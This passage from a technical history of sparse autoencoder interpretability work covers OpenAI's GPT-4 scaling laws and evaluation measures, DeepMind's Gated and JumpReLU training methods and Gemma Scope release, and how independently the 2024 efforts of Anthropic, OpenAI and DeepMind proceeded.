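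The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. For GPT-4, its constant $\alpha$ is −0.50, and its coefficients are 0.26 for sparsity ($\beta_k$), −0.017 for width ($\beta_n$) and −0.042 for the product of their logarithms ($\gamma$). The second term does not depend on width, so the team calls it the irreducible loss. Its constant $\zeta$ is −1.32 and its coefficient $\eta$ is −0.085.

For $k = 32$ and $n = 2^{20}$, about a million latents, $\ln k$ is 3.47 and $\ln n$ is 13.86. The first exponent is −0.50 + 0.90 − 0.24 − 2.02 = −1.85, which gives 0.16. The second is −1.32 − 0.29 = −1.61, which gives 0.20. The total is 0.36, so the SAE does not account for 36% of the variation in GPT-4's activations. The table gives the same calculation for $n = 2^{24}$, the width of the largest SAE, and for a less sparse setting.

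| $k$ | Width | Reducible part | Irreducible part | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $2^{20}$ | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 32 | $2^{24}$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | $2^{20}$ | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 128 | $2^{24}$ | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At $k$ = 32, making the SAE sixteen times wider lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.30, and two thirds of the remaining error would persist at any width. Quadrupling the number of active latents helps more than the extra width does, but each token then takes longer to interpret. Because $\gamma$ is negative, extra width also helps more at higher $k$. Halving the part of the error that width can reduce takes about 70 times as many latents at $k$ = 32 and about 23 times as many at $k$ = 128.

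The values at $2^{24}$ are extrapolations. OpenAI's researchers did not have the compute to train the 16-million-latent SAE until its error stopped falling, so they left it out of the fit. The law also applies only while $k$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions in the residual stream, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

The curves fitted substantially worse without an irreducible error term. This surprised the team, who had expected the error to fall towards zero because a wide enough SAE can in principle reconstruct anything. Their guess is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, including some that are close to pure noise. To test this, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional data and found that the error fell with width as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with roughly $n^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small. Noise in the activations could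 therefore bend the curve in the way they observed.

Later researchers have considered another cause. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, a 2024 paper, found that some models represent the days of the week as positions on a circle, which a single direction cannot capture. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) formally analyzes how such multi-dimensional features, or manifolds, could affect scaling laws. A wide SAE might use its extra latents to cover one circle ever more finely instead of finding new concepts. The error would still fall smoothly, so the scaling law would not reveal the problem.

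The number of tokens needed to train an SAE to convergence on GPT-4 grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Compute grows as width times tokens, or $n^{1.65}$, so going from 12 million to a billion latents would take about 1,500 times more compute. The Sonnet paper's cruder assumption, that data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, gives nearly 7,000 times more. Gao's team warn that their exponent cannot hold indefinitely, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal.

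OpenAI trained SAEs with $k$ = 32 on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. Larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly with width than it did for smaller models. This may be partly because larger models have more features active on each token, so 32 latents capture less of what the models represent.

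### Four measures of quality

Anthropic's researchers had said there was no standard for judging an SAE. Gao's team proposed four measures and applied them mostly to GPT-2 small.

**Downstream loss.** As Cunningham and colleagues had done, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse its predictions became. At the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs worsened the predictions less than the other designs did, so they seem to keep more of the information the model uses.

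OpenAI also ran this test on GPT-4 with the 16-million-latent SAE, and how good the result looks depends on the comparison. Earlier papers compared the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting the activations to zero. By that standard the SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss, but zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. For example, with invented numbers, if a model's loss is 2 and rises to 12 when a researcher zeroes the stream, an SAE that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves the loss at 2.18. The loss of language models falls so slowly with compute that a gap of 0.18 can represent an enormous amount of training.

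The team therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as GPT-4 with OpenAI's best SAE spliced into a single layer. The estimate was 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4. This doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's features, since the last tenfold increase in compute may add fairly few of them. But what the SAE missed presumably accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and a weaker model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use SAEs to study what the strongest models can do.

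**Known features.** A good SAE ought to contain latents for concepts researchers already expect to find. The team assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a review is positive, whether a text is in a particular language, or whether a person is a journalist. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent and recorded the best score any single latent achieved. TopK latents did better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than single dimensions of the residual stream. On GPT-4, the scores improved during training even though the SAE was not trained on the tasks' labels.

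This measure takes little compute and doesn't depend on how the SAE was trained, but it assumes that the model represents these 61 distinctions as separate features. The team acknowledges this and calls the scores noisy. Anthropic's researchers liked the idea of an external test but also questioned which tasks should have their own latent.

A description of a latent can miss cases where the latent is active (low recall) or predict activity where there is none (low precision). OpenAI's earlier work on neurons had found one that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "active on the word stop" has high recall for this neuron but low precision, because it also predicts activity wherever else "stop" appears. The automatic scoring method used at the time still gave it a good score.

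Precision in this sense corresponds to the sensitivity that Anthropic had trouble measuring for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Gao's team measured it by accepting a much simpler kind of explanation. Their program takes a passage that activates a latent, shortens it to the fewest final tokens that still activate it, and tests which of those tokens it can replace with a wildcard. This produces a set of short text patterns that the program can check against new text with little compute. On GPT-2 small, the explanations for TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, and at least 0.9 times the precision.

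The team also ran GPT-2 small with each latent's value predicted from its patterns alone. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each word from the previous word. That is a low bar, and the conference version adds that the patterns leave most of the SAE's reconstruction unexplained. Such patterns could never describe a latent like Anthropic's code-error latent, so the measure favours latents that track particular words.

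If a latent corresponds to a real step in the model's computation, removing it should change only a few predictions. The researchers removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible token over 16 token positions. To estimate the effective number of scores that changed, they divided the sum of the absolute changes by the square root of the sum of their squares, and squared the result. This gives exactly $m$ if $m$ scores change by the same amount and the others don't change. Removing a latent affected an effective 10–14% of all scores. Removing a single channel of the residual stream affected 60%, close to the 64% expected from random changes.

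All four measures generally improved as the SAEs got wider, which is stronger evidence for scaling than a falling reconstruction error. The results for sparsity were mixed. Raising $k$ made the text-pattern explanations worse but made the effects sparser and, up to a point, improved the classification scores. At $k$ = 512, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, most of the trends broke down because the SAE learned many latents that were active much of the time. The measures therefore support building wider SAEs but don't show which $k$ to use, and $k$ determines how many latents a person must read for each token.

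### What OpenAI conceded and what it added

OpenAI found some GPT-4 latents that were active on one concept in several languages, one for phrases about people or things being flawed, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But when the team looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, many latents had no single consistent meaning, "especially in GPT-4". The team hoped that better techniques and more scale would fix this. OpenAI also said that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid, and that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents.

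Another weakness is that the passages are only 64 tokens long, or a few sentences, while much of GPT-4's interesting behavior spans pages. Short passages may also make the SAE's reconstruction look better than it would on longer text, since the team found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are active by then.

The researchers reported little on controlling the model. They found a profanity latent in GPT-2 small and reduced swearing by forcing it to negative values, although the model still copied swear words from its prompt. They reported nothing for GPT-4 like Anthropic's experiments on the forgotten word or the code errors, so the Sonnet paper remained the better evidence on whether a large model uses its latents.

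OpenAI's main addition was a way to train wide SAEs without most of the latents going dead, described in enough detail for others to copy. One author, answering questions on the forum, called the engineering a big part of the contribution and hoped the recipe would help the field reach the method's limits sooner. OpenAI also released its code and SAEs for GPT-2 small, which let people outside the company test the method themselves, though they could only browse the GPT-4 latents in a viewer.

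Within about eight months, Anthropic's researchers had found other ways to solve the two problems that OpenAI's recipe addressed, shrinkage and dead latents. By January 2025, Anthropic was recommending a setup based on Google DeepMind's JumpReLU rule, with its own small penalty on inactive latents to keep them from dying. The 10% figure would have been harder for anyone else to produce, because it required both GPT-4's activations and a series of comparable smaller models. It gave researchers their first rough estimate of how much of a frontier model's ability one of the largest SAEs ever trained failed to preserve.

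## Google DeepMind's training methods and the Gemma Scope release

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published two new ways of training SAEs in 2024. The Gated SAE came out in April, a month before Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the JumpReLU SAE in July. On 31 July the team announced Gemma Scope, a free collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and the technical paper followed in August.

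### Gated autoencoders

The Gated design was a response to shrinkage. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue that the encoder both detects which latents are active and estimates how strongly they activate, and that only detection needs a penalty.

They gave each latent two readings of the activation, one for each job:

$$g_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b^{\mathrm{gate}}_i, \qquad m_i = e^{r_i}\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b^{\mathrm{mag}}_i$$

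$$f_i = \mathbb{1}[g_i > 0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[g_i>0]$ is 1 when the gate reading $g_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the gate determines whether the latent is active and $m_i$ supplies its value. Both readings use the same direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ and differ only in scale and offset, which adds two parameters per latent. The team also tried giving the two readings separate directions, which was more flexible but did slightly worse.

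A gate that is either open or shut gives gradient-based training nothing to work with, because a tiny change in $g_i$ almost never changes the output. The team got round this with a loss of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f})\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i) + \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{g}))\|^2$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty only to the gate readings, so the penalty no longer acts directly on the values used in the reconstruction. On its own, this penalty would close every gate, so the third term requires the gate readings to reconstruct the activation too. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, because the shrunken gate readings would otherwise distort the decoder's directions. When the team let the third term update the decoder,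 the results got worse.

Running the decoder twice raises the compute for each training step by up to 50%, so the team gave the standard ReLU SAEs 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. The table shows three of the resulting SAEs for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a first-generation Gemma model whose own prediction loss on the test text was 2.54. The last column is the SAE's average output size relative to the size that would minimise the error, so 1 means no shrinkage.

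| Design | Width | L0 | Model's loss with the SAE spliced in | Increase in loss | Relative output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 196,608 | 27.8 | 3.03 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gated | 131,072 | 28.0 | 2.79 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Gated | 131,072 | 12.3 | 3.03 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

At the same L0, the Gated SAE increased the model's loss about half as much as the standard SAE did, and it matched the standard SAE's loss increase with fewer than half as many active latents. The gap looks much smaller when measured as the share of loss recovered (98.5% for the Gated SAE and 97.2% for the standard SAE), for the same reason as with OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE.

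The comparison is harder to interpret at some other layers. At layer 27, only 1–3% of the standard SAEs' latents were alive, compared with 29–34% of the Gated ones, so some of the Gated advantage there may reflect poor training of the standard SAEs. The team wrote that it found few patterns in which runs had problems with dead latents.

Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of the gain from Gated SAEs. On a one-layer model, the researchers froze a standard SAE's directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap, so the Gated SAEs must also have learned better directions. Two months later, OpenAI reached the same conclusion about TopK SAEs.

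The team also had people rate whether each of 342 latents was interpretable, without knowing which design it came from. With "no", "maybe" and "yes" scored as 0, 1 and 2, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than those from the other design. The 90% confidence interval for the difference was 0 to 0.26, and the researchers claimed only that the two designs were comparable.

### From gates to thresholds

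Because the two readings share a direction, the gate opens exactly when $m_i$ exceeds a fixed number, $\theta_i = b^{\mathrm{mag}}_i - e^{r_i}b^{\mathrm{gate}}_i$. A Gated encoder is therefore an ordinary encoder with a different activation rule, known as JumpReLU:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An example from the April paper's appendix shows why this helps. Suppose the reading along some direction has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when a feature is present, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when it is absent. A ReLU that subtracts nothing gets the strength right but is active on half of the tokens where the feature is absent. Subtracting 1 first lowers that share to 16%, but a reading of 2 now comes out as 1. Doubling the output would restore the average, but readings of 1.5 and 2.5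 would then come out as 1 and 3. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 is also active on 16% of the tokens where the feature is absent, but it leaves readings of 1.5 and 2.5 unchanged.

In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the gate and its extra loss term and trained the thresholds directly. They also replaced the L1 penalty with a charge for each active latent, whatever its value:

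$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$$

Here $\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$ is the number of active latents. Suppose a single latent should have the value 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. With the L1 penalty, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + 0.5f$, which is lowest at $f = 0.75$. With the new penalty, the loss is 1 if the latent is off and $(1-f)^2 + 0.5$ if it is on. The loss is therefore lowest at exactly $f = 1$, because the penalty is the same for any active value.

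### Training a threshold that has no gradient

Earlier researchers had avoided this penalty because gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. On any one token, moving $\theta_i$ slightly changes nothing unless the latent's reading happens to lie exactly at the threshold, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over all tokens does change smoothly. If $\theta_i$ rises a little, a small share of tokens fall below it, and on those tokens the latent switches off. The team worked out the gradient of this average:

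$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid z_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

In this formula $z_i$ is the latent's reading before the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often readings fall near the threshold. $I_i$ is the amount by which the squared error would rise if the latent switched off on such a token. For decoder directions of length 1,

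$$I_i = 2\theta_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}_i) - \theta_i^2,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the error that remains when latent $i$ is off and the others stay as they are. For example, let the threshold be 0.5 and $\lambda$ be 0.1. If the remaining error has a component of 0.6 along the latent's direction, then $I_i$ is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. The latent is worth more than it costs, the gradient is positive, and training lowers the threshold so that the latent is active more often. If the component is only 0.3, $I_i$ is 0.05, which is less than the cost, and training raises the threshold. The threshold settles where borderline activations are on average just worth their price.

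The training program has to estimate this gradient from a batch of a few thousand tokens, in which almost no reading equals the threshold exactly. So it uses the tokens whose readings fall within a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold:

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(\mathbf{x}_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{z_i(\mathbf{x}_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

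$N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $K$ is 1 inside the window and 0 outside it. Programmers don't have to code this sum directly. The program uses the real jump to compute the SAE's output, but computes gradients with artificial slopes, which are $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$ for the JumpReLU and $-1/\varepsilon$ for the count of active latents. Both slopes apply only inside the window. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, was already old, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that these particular slopes produce exactly the sum above.

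A window that is too wide biases the estimate by including tokens that are not really borderline, while one that is too narrow includes so few tokens that the estimate is mostly noise and the thresholds may not train at all. The team scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1 and found that $\varepsilon = 0.001$ then worked across models and layers.

The penalty sends no gradient to the encoder or decoder weights, so only the reconstruction loss trains them, while the thresholds control sparsity. This resembles TopK, except that the number of active latents can vary from token to token. JumpReLU avoids the sorting step in TopK and the second decoder pass in the Gated design.

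The team trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, at three layers and three places in each layer. JumpReLU consistently reconstructed the activations better than the Gated design at the same L0 and, by the team's own measurements, at least matched TopK. Its main weakness was a group of latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be harder to interpret. There were fewer than 80 of these, less than 0.06% of the total, but 80 such latents would supply at least eight of the active latents on an average token, and every SAE in that test had an L0 below 100. The researchers thought a modified loss might remove them, but suspected that it could also raise JumpReLU's error towards that of the Gated SAEs, which have few such latents.

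### What Gemma Scope contains

Gemma Scope applies the JumpReLU method to whole models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 78 sites, and the 9B model has 42 layers and 126 sites. The counts below are calculated from the published list of SAEs and exclude variants that differ only in sparsity.

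| Model | SAEs | Total latents | Widths available at every site | Million-latent SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 163 | 10.5 million | 16,384 and 65,536 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 259 | 22.6 million | 16,384 and 131,072 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | 0.4 million | none | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 6 | 0.4 million | none | 0 |

Gemma Scope has 431 SAEs with about 34 million latents, not counting versions at different sparsity levels, which agrees with the team's "more than 400" and "more than 30 million". With those versions, the release contains more than 2,000 SAEs, or about five for each of the 431. The team warned that many latents probably overlap, as expected when SAEs of two widths are trained on the same site. Anthropic had trained a single SAE with about as many latents, 33.6 million, on one layer of Sonnet.

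The release includes SAEs at every power of two from 16,384 to 524,288 latents for one middle layer of each of the two smaller models, trained with matching sparsity settings. Researchers can use these to study feature splitting by tracking what happens to a latent as the dictionary grows. The release also includes transcoders for the 2B model, which are networks that predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself.

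Lieberum and colleagues also released notebooks for loading the SAEs and training new JumpReLU SAEs, along with Mishax, the internal tool they had used to access Gemma's activations. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, hosted a demonstration. The SAE weights are licensed for reuse with attribution, while the Gemma models have separate terms.

### Why every layer matters

An SAE at one layer shows which latents are active there, and steering can show that a latent affects the output. But the SAE doesn't show which earlier step produced the latent or which later step uses it.

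Anthropic's experiment with a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball used latents from only one middle layer, so it could not show whether the model first found the team and then the state, or which layers did either. A researcher with SAEs at every site could look for the first layer where a California latent becomes active, check whether attention or the MLP produced it, and then switch off earlier latents one at a time to see which ones it depends on. Repeating this back to the input gives a circuit, a map of the steps that lead to an output.

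Samuel Marks and others had built such maps out of SAE latents for small models. Lieberum and colleagues say they aimed to scale this up, hoping it would help explain what larger models do when they reason step by step or learn from examples in the prompt. Outsiders cannot do this kind of work on a closed model, even if its owner publishes a list of latents, because every step requires running the model with something changed.

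Full coverage makes circuit tracing possible, but it remains difficult. Each SAE leaves some error, and many nodes in Marks's maps represented that error. The team also trained each SAE separately, so a latent at layer 10 has no built-in link to its counterpart at layer 11. The Gemma Scope paper lists matching latents across layers among its open problems, along with handling features that the model spreads over several layers.

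The transcoders were meant to make it easier to trace how an MLP computes its output from its input. An SAE trained on an MLP's output breaks down what the MLP produced, but the computation itself still runs through neurons that respond to many things at once. A transcoder replaces that computation with its own latents. At the same L0, however, Gemma Scope's transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than its MLP SAEs did, the reverse of what earlier researchers had found on GPT-2 small. The team suggested several possible reasons, including errors in either group's code and the possibility that transcoders scale less well to larger or more modern models.

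### The cost

Lieberum and colleagues reported that training Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. In Google DeepMind's announcement, they put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute for producing the outputs of a larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned from. The two figures agree if training Gemma 2 9B took about a third more compute than training GPT-3, which is plausible for a much smaller model trained on far more text.

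The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, where a pebibyte (PiB) is about 1.1 million gigabytes and equals 1,024 tebibytes (TiB). The paper's figure for one site of Gemma 2 9B is about 100 TiB, which is easy to check. The residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token, each number takes 4 bytes, and most SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens:

$$8\times10^{9} \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes} \approx 104\ \text{TiB}$$

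At that rate, the 126 sites of the 9B model need about 12.8 PiB. The paper gives about 17 PiB for all the sites of both smaller models, which leaves roughly 4 PiB for the 78 sites of the 2B model, whose activation vectors are shorter. The rest of the 20 PiB was for the SAEs trained for 16 billion tokens, the 27B model and some spare data.

The team estimated that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days costs at least ten times less than regenerating them with the language model. With the activations saved, the researchers could retrain an SAE at a new sparsity level whenever they wanted.

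Eight of Google's third-generation TPU chips took 45 milliseconds to train an SAE with 131,072 latents on a batch of 4,096 tokens, so training on 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours. A university group could manage that for one site, but it would also need either the compute to generate activations during training or roughly 100 TiB of stored activations on disks that could read more than a gibibyte per second. Almost no one outside a large company could do this for 204 sites, at two widths and several sparsity levels each.

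### How well the SAEs did

The team's main test was to splice each SAE into Gemma and measure how much the model's predictions worsened. The test used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each, much longer than OpenAI's passages.

Residual-stream SAEs degraded the language model's predictions more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs did, even though their relative reconstruction error was roughly the same. The team attributes this to the residual stream being a bottleneck. A small drop in prediction quality is therefore weak evidence that an MLP SAE has captured what its MLP does.

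Wider SAEs reconstructed better at the same L0, as Anthropic and OpenAI had found. Most latents were active less often in the wider SAEs, except for a group of very frequently active latents that JumpReLU tends to produce. The team doubted that the widest SAE is always best, because a wide SAE may use its extra latents for common combinations of features it already has, such as one latent for "red triangle" in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle".

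Reconstruction error also depended on a token's position in the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, it started near zero and climbed steeply over the first few tokens. For the residual stream, it then rose slowly before levelling off, which fits OpenAI's observation that later tokens are harder to reconstruct.

The SAEs' results also varied by type of text, and were best on a dataset of formulaic mathematics questions and worst on European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The team suspects the multilingual result was poor because the training text, which followed the mix used for the first Gemma models, was mostly English. Gemma Scope is therefore likely to miss more of Gemma's activity on text in other languages.

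Gemma Scope's main SAEs were trained on base models, which only predict text, while most safety questions are about models tuned to follow instructions. The researchers had the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with the base-model SAEs and with SAEs trained on the tuned model itself. The base-model SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the others but had higher reconstruction error. The team speculated that tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next word. If so, the base-model SAEs may miss the features that distinguish an assistant from a text predictor, with little effect on the loss.

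The paper reuses the interpretability ratings from July. Five people judged 405 latents without knowing which design they came from, and found JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents about equally interpretable. The three designs also scored similarly when Google's Gemini Flash model described each latent and then predicted its activations from the description. An untrained SAE with random weights scored clearly above zero on this test, so a modest score alone is weak evidence of interpretability.

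### What the release left out and what it added

Gemma Scope provides no direct evidence about frontier models. The largest model it covers, Gemma 2 27B, has SAEs at only three of its 46 layers, all on the residual stream with 131,072 latents each. Only six SAEs in the collection reach a million latents, and the largest from Anthropic and OpenAI have far more.

The narrow width limits which concepts the SAEs can represent. If the link Anthropic found in Sonnet between a concept's frequency and the number of live latents also holds for Gemma, an SAE with 131,072 latents would usually have latents for concepts that appear once in 100,000 tokens but miss most that appear once in a million. The widest Sonnet SAE, with about 12 million live latents, could represent concepts about 90 times rarer.

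Lieberum and colleagues also reported no steering experiments or circuit analyses. They listed open questions for other researchers, including whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model and whether they improve jailbreak detection over fair baselines.

Gemma Scope let outsiders run the model and its SAEs together on their own text, change any latent at any layer, and see the effects, none of which they could do with Sonnet or GPT-4. Some of this was already possible with GPT-2 small, because Joseph Bloom had released SAEs for every residual-stream layer of that model earlier in 2024, and OpenAI had released its own. But Gemma 2 9B is roughly 70 times larger than GPT-2 small and far more capable, and Gemma Scope also covers the attention and MLP outputs, which researchers need to identify which part of a layer produced an effect. Google later extended the approach to the Gemma 3 family,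 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as combining SAEs with transcoders.

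## How independent the three programmes were: dates, acknowledgements and staff moves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar results within ten weeks in 2024. The publication dates, acknowledgements and author lists contain some evidence that the teams made their discoveries independently, some that they learned from one another as they went, and some that they took the same obvious next step after the papers of autumn 2023.

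### A year of publications

The timeline starts with the two 2023 papers that the later teams built on. Most of Anthropic's entries come from the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where its interpretability team posts papers and informal notes.

| Date | Group | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | SAEs on two small open models |
| 4 October 2023 | Anthropic | SAEs on a one-layer model |
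| January 2024 | Anthropic | Notes on ghost grads and on latents in an eight-layer model |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Notes on changes that improve SAE training |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Notes revising some of that advice |
| 19 April 2024 | Google DeepMind | First set of informal notes on SAEs |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gated SAE paper |
| April 2024 | Anthropic | Notes on a new training recipe and on scaling laws |
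| 21 May 2024 | Anthropic | SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet |
| 6 June 2024 | OpenAI | SAEs on GPT-4 |
| 13 June 2024 | Anthropic | Post on the engineering behind the Sonnet work |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Notes testing the Gated and TopK designs |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | JumpReLU paper |
| 31 July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Announcement of Gemma Scope |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope technical paper |
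| August 2024 | Anthropic | Notes on measuring how interpretable latents are |

Anthropic published its paper on Sonnet 230 days after its paper on a one-layer model. OpenAI published its paper 16 days later, and Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 55 days after that.

Anthropic published much of its intervening work in notes. In January, it asked readers to treat them like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The February notes listed changes that had improved SAE training, and by March Anthropic was revising the list. Researchers elsewhere could pick up a technique within weeks of Anthropic trying it, and could also see when Anthropic revised its view.

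In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Nanda (2024) credited Anthropic's monthly notes as the inspiration for the update's format. He said his team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. He posted this 32 days before Anthropic's paper on Sonnet, so DeepMind was trying to scale SAEs before Anthropic had published evidence that they worked on a large production model.

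OpenAI was harder to follow from outside because, unlike the other two companies, it did not post running notes. It had released SAEs for GPT-2 earlier in 2024 as part of a debugging tool, but most outsiders first saw its work on GPT-4 on 6 June.

### Techniques that passed between the teams

Gao's team at OpenAI used Anthropic's work at almost every stage. Their baseline was Anthropic's ReLU SAE from October 2023, and they kept its method for choosing the starting offset and its fixed-length decoder directions. When they trained baselines on GPT-4, they switched to settings from Anthropic's April notes, such as raising the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5% of training. They also followed those notes in their first approach to scaling and in measuring how few outputs change when a latent is removed.

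The Sonnet paper also influenced OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, published only 16 days later. Gao and his co-authors adopt the Sonnet paper's definition of a dead latent, follow its method of searching for latents relevant to a behaviour, and cite its largest SAE to show how serious the problem of dead latents is.

The scaling-law method was in use at OpenAI before it was at Anthropic. It goes back to a 2020 paper on language models whose authors include Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who also co-wrote OpenAI's SAE paper, and Tom Henighan, who led Anthropic's SAE project in 2024.

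OpenAI also drew on DeepMind's work. Tom Dupré la Tour, one of Gao's co-authors, built a version of the Gated SAE as a baseline within weeks of its publication in April.

In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, a technique they credit jointly to Anthropic and OpenAI. They also subtract an offset before encoding and correct the decoder's gradients, both following Anthropic's 2023 paper.

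Anthropic borrowed less for its May paper. Templeton and colleagues cited DeepMind's Gated design as a promising answer to shrinkage but trained with the older ReLU and L1 penalty. They also cited an experiment in DeepMind's April notes that steered a model with SAE latents, so Golden Gate Claude was not the first demonstration of such steering. Anthropic tested OpenAI's and DeepMind's designs in its June notes.

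### Conversations and careers

OpenAI's acknowledgements are the best evidence of direct contact. Gao and his co-authors thank Trenton Bricken, first author of Anthropic's 2023 paper and a co-author of the Sonnet paper, for comments on an earlier draft. They also thank 19 people for "valuable discussions". Five of the 19 co-wrote the Sonnet paper: Bricken, Hoagy Cunningham, Tristan Hume, Chris Olah and Adly Templeton. Two more, Neel Nanda and Vikrant Varma, co-wrote Gemma Scope. The list also includes two of Cunningham's four co-authors on his September 2023 paper.

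Neither of the other two teams thanks anyone from a rival company. Templeton and colleagues name Anthropic staff and departments. Lieberum and colleagues mostly thank other Google staff, the people behind the Neuronpedia website, and outside testers. But acknowledgements depend on a team's habits as well as on whom its members talked to, so Olah and Nanda may have learned as much as they passed on in the conversations that Gao's team acknowledges.

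Some expertise moved when people changed jobs. Cunningham was first author of the September 2023 paper on SAEs trained on the residual stream of small models. Anthropic's team trained its own SAEs on MLP neurons that autumn, and Cunningham was not an author of the resulting paper. By May 2024 he was an author of the Sonnet paper. According to its statement of contributions, he tested whether SAEs would work on Sonnet's residual stream instead of its MLP neurons. He also analysed which concepts get their own latents. So Anthropic's choice of where to train its largest SAEs rested partly on work by someone who had already used the residual stream elsewhere.

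Other careers linked all three companies:

- Neel Nanda, who led DeepMind's interpretability team, was a co-author of an Anthropic paper on activation functions in 2022.
- Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Anthropic wrote an influential 2020 essay on neural circuits with Gabriel Goh. Goh later suggested the TopK rule to OpenAI's SAE team.
- Monte MacDiarmid, who contributed steering examples to the Sonnet paper, had worked on an earlier steering method with Alex Turner. Turner was at DeepMind in 2024, and the Gemma Scope team thanks him.

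These links are unsurprising in such a small field, but they make it hard to treat the three programmes as separate experiments that happened to agree.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in mid-May, shortly before it released the team's paper on 6 June. Both are among the paper's nine authors, and their co-authors thank a colleague, David Farhi, for supporting the work after the two left. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. His move came too late to explain any similarity between the May and June papers, though it could have affected what each company did next.

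### What was already under way on 21 May

This part is inference, because none of the companies has published a log of its experiments.

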